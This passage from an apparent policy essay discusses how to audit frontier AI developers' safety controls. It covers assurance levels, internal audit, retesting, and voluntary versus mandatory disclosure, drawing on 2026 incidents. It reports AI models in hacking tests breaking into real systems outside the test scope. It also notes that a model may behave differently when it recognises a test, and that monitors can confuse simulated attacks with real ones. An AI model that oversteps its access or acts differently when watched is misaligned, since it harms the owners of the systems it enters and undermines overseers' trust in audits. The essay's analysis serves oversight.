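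Testing more often doesn't solve this, because the same doubt applies to every test. An auditor who relies only on tests that the model might recognise can't draw firm conclusions about how it will behave in use. The doubt doesn't affect conclusions about controls that work however the model interprets its situation. For example, a machine with no internet connection stays offline even if the model running on it treats the exercise as a game.

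There is also no accepted test for whether a safety control is good enough. Suppose an auditor sends a filter 1,000 forbidden requests and it blocks 990. The auditor can report that rate, but whether 99% is enough depends on how many people will try to get past the filter and what they could do with the answers they get. No audit can settle this without an agreed threshold, whatever period it covers. The auditor can still say whether the filter ran as the company described.

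Small samples are also likely to miss rare failures. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to a break-in. An auditor who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 96% chance of missing all six, and would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Software can scan them all, but Irregular points out that most monitoring tools also flag the attacks that a hacking test is meant to provoke. Auditors of such tests need tools that can tell an attack on the simulated target from an attack on a real one.

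The shortage of qualified assessors is easier to overcome, though it makes today's audits less reliable. Four leading developers, all competitors, hired the same testing firm, Irregular, so one mistake affected all of them. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy described keeping tested models off the internet as a matter of "basic control measures". Irregular was evidently good enough at measuring hacking ability for all four to hire it, but securing a test network is a different skill. A second opinion would be more useful if there were more assessors with both skills.

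Secrecy mainly affects who can use the audit results. An auditor may reach a sound conclusion that only the company's directors can read in full, because the details would help attackers or competitors. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving auditors different levels of access by role, having them read sensitive files in a closed "clean room", and limiting how long their access lasts. These measures let an auditor see more, but the public still has to trust a summary, even if audits are frequent.

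### What the four assurance levels would allow an auditor to say

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from short reviews of particular systems to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. The table applies them to a biological-weapons filter.

| Level | How the auditor works | Possible conclusion | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reviews particular systems for a limited time and relies heavily on the company's information | The filter worked on the routes that the company described | Whether there are other routes |
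| 2 | Sees more non-public information and looks at the organisation as well as its systems | The description also matches the internal records that the auditor checked | Whether the company withheld other records |
| 3 | Takes less of the company's account on trust | Evidence gathered largely by the auditor supports the description | Whether the company has hidden a gap with some skill |
| 4 | Checks continuously, using methods meant to withstand deception | The company is not deceiving the auditor about anything material | Whether the filter is good enough, and whether there are gaps that nobody has noticed |

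Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI generally. Stating an audit's level would stop a company from presenting a few weeks' review as proof that it has nothing to hide. But the levels are mainly about trust, and Anthropic's missing filter was a mistake. An auditor could have confirmed at level 4 that everyone was honest and still missed the problem. Comparing the filter's logs with a list of everyone who had access to the models might have revealed it, even at level 1.

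Brundage and colleagues want each finding to lapse under certain conditions. This would work best if the developer's software automatically alerted the auditor when a condition was met, for example when engineers change the setting that switches the filter off. Otherwise a published finding could keep circulating for months after it stopped being true. A fixed expiry date would be a useful backstop, particularly for events outside the company, such as the launch of a new website.

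### Internal audit, retesting and protected disclosure

An internal audit team could find failures sooner because it is there all year. Under the proposal from Gomez and colleagues, a chief audit executive would draw up a plan based on the company's main risks, and the board would approve it. The team could consist of employees, an outside firm, or employees supported by outside specialists. Using employees keeps secrets inside the company, but they may struggle to stay independent. With a mixed team, the company can show its most sensitive material to only a few employees and still bring in scarce expertise.

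Audits of the models themselves are the most expensive kind and the most likely to delay a release. Checks on logging, access and network connections cost less because conventional IT auditors already have most of the skills needed. If the contract allowed it, such an auditor could have tried to reach an outside website from one of Irregular's test machines without knowing anything about how the model worked. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice must already make the board or an equivalent body responsible for assurance about how they manage the most serious risks. Internal audit is one way to provide that assurance.

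An internal audit team reports to the board, so outsiders hear only what the board passes on. Gomez and colleagues also cite the researcher Jonas Schuett's concern that genuine independence is hard to preserve in a fast-moving company led by its founders. Even so, the internal team's list of failures would give an external auditor a much better starting point than asking generally whether anything had gone wrong.

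Another proposal is to retest a control whenever something relevant changes. Irregular wants to review its scenarios before every run, in case a fictional name has come to match a real one. Woodward pointed out that this fixes the problem only if the match arose after Irregular designed the scenario. If staff overlooked an existing website, they need a better search as well. The firm typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, so any retest has to be quick. A program that tries to connect each machine to the internet would take very little time.

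Retesting after changes works only if someone notices the change. The flag that disabled Anthropic's filter would not have prompted a retest, because nobody realised what it did to the contractors' traffic. Tests on fixed or random dates would still be needed to catch such cases.

Protected disclosure would make it safer for a company to tell its auditor about a failure. A regulator could promise to reduce or waive penalties for companies that report a failure promptly and fix it, as the EPA does for pollution. The protection would have to exclude deliberate wrongdoing and leave victims free to sue, or companies could escape responsibility by reporting to the auditor. It would also be weaker if another government could still cite the report in a lawsuit, as California has cited OpenAI's.

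Employees also need protection, since they often learn of failures first. According to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026), Meta employees posted concerns that the company's Muse agent might be mixing up conversations from different accounts and exposing private data. An auditor with access to those posts could have investigated without waiting for management to decide whether the concerns were serious.

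### Should disclosure stay voluntary?

Much of what the public knows about the failures of 2026 came from voluntary disclosure. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic's search, which no regulator had ordered. Irregular alerted the other developers within days of hearing from Anthropic. A company that expected a penalty for each case it found might have searched less thoroughly or consulted its lawyers first.

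Early technical rules could also lock in a bad test. Real attackers use the internet, so a ban on internet access during hacking tests could make the tests safer but leave developers with a worse idea of what their models can do once released. Irregular did cut off all access for the models it tests, according to Semafor, but it argues that some tests need controlled access to be realistic. Matt Fredrikson, whose company Gray Swan also tests models, told Semafor that "you probably need new best practices". Meeting a technical rule also does not guarantee safety, since the Davis-Besse nuclear plant met its legal limit on leaks while acid ate through the reactor head.

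Voluntary disclosure lets a company decide which failures matter, and Google decided that three break-ins didn't. Anthropic and OpenAI can also revise the documents that define their obligations. A developer that discloses its failures draws attention that rivals avoid by not disclosing theirs. Anthropic, for example, had to answer a congressman's questions about its break-ins while the public still didn't know about Google's.

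This last problem could get worse with time. Customers who see a list of incidents at one company and none at another may well choose the second, so the candid company could lose business partly because its competitor said nothing. A duty to disclose that applied to both companies would remove the silent company's advantage, if it were enforced.

### Binding duties with open technical criteria

A law passed today could require a developer to tell its external auditor about every control failure it knows of, whether or not anyone was hurt, and to let an outsider check the repair. Lawmakers could add technical criteria later, as better tests appear.

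The law would still need to define a failure. It could base the definition on the developer's written description of each control, and add any case where a model enters a system without permission. Developers might respond by writing vaguer descriptions, so the auditor would need the right to report that a description was too vague to test or narrower than the previous year's.

Such duties would have helped to a limited extent in 2026. Google's auditor would have heard about the break-ins around the end of July. Anthropic's would have learned of the missing filter in April and could have checked whether the filter was now running on the contractors' traffic. But neither duty helps with failures that staff haven't noticed or recognised. To help uncover those, the law would also have to require logs for every route to a model and let the auditor compare them with independent records.

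Auditors could receive far more reports than they can use. To manage the volume, they could ask developers to report serious failures immediately and minor ones in a quarterly list, and they could regrade any failure themselves. Smaller companies can fairly object to the cost, and some AI start-ups have warned that more regulation would make it harder to compete with larger rivals, according to The Business Times. A disclosure law could apply only to companies above a revenue threshold, as parts of California's SB 53 do.

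The duty to disclose also needs a stronger penalty than the fines in the state laws. For example, a developer that misled its auditor could be barred from releasing new models until an outsider had checked its controls. This resembles the NRC's power to keep a reactor closed, and it would give the developer a reason to cooperate with the check.

On balance, this middle course is better than waiting for complete technical standards, because neither duty depends on knowing what a perfect filter looks like. Its one serious risk is that an auditor could truthfully report that a developer had disclosed and repaired every failure it knew of, and readers could conclude that the developer's models were safe. The auditor should have to state in the same report that nobody has established whether the controls are sufficient.
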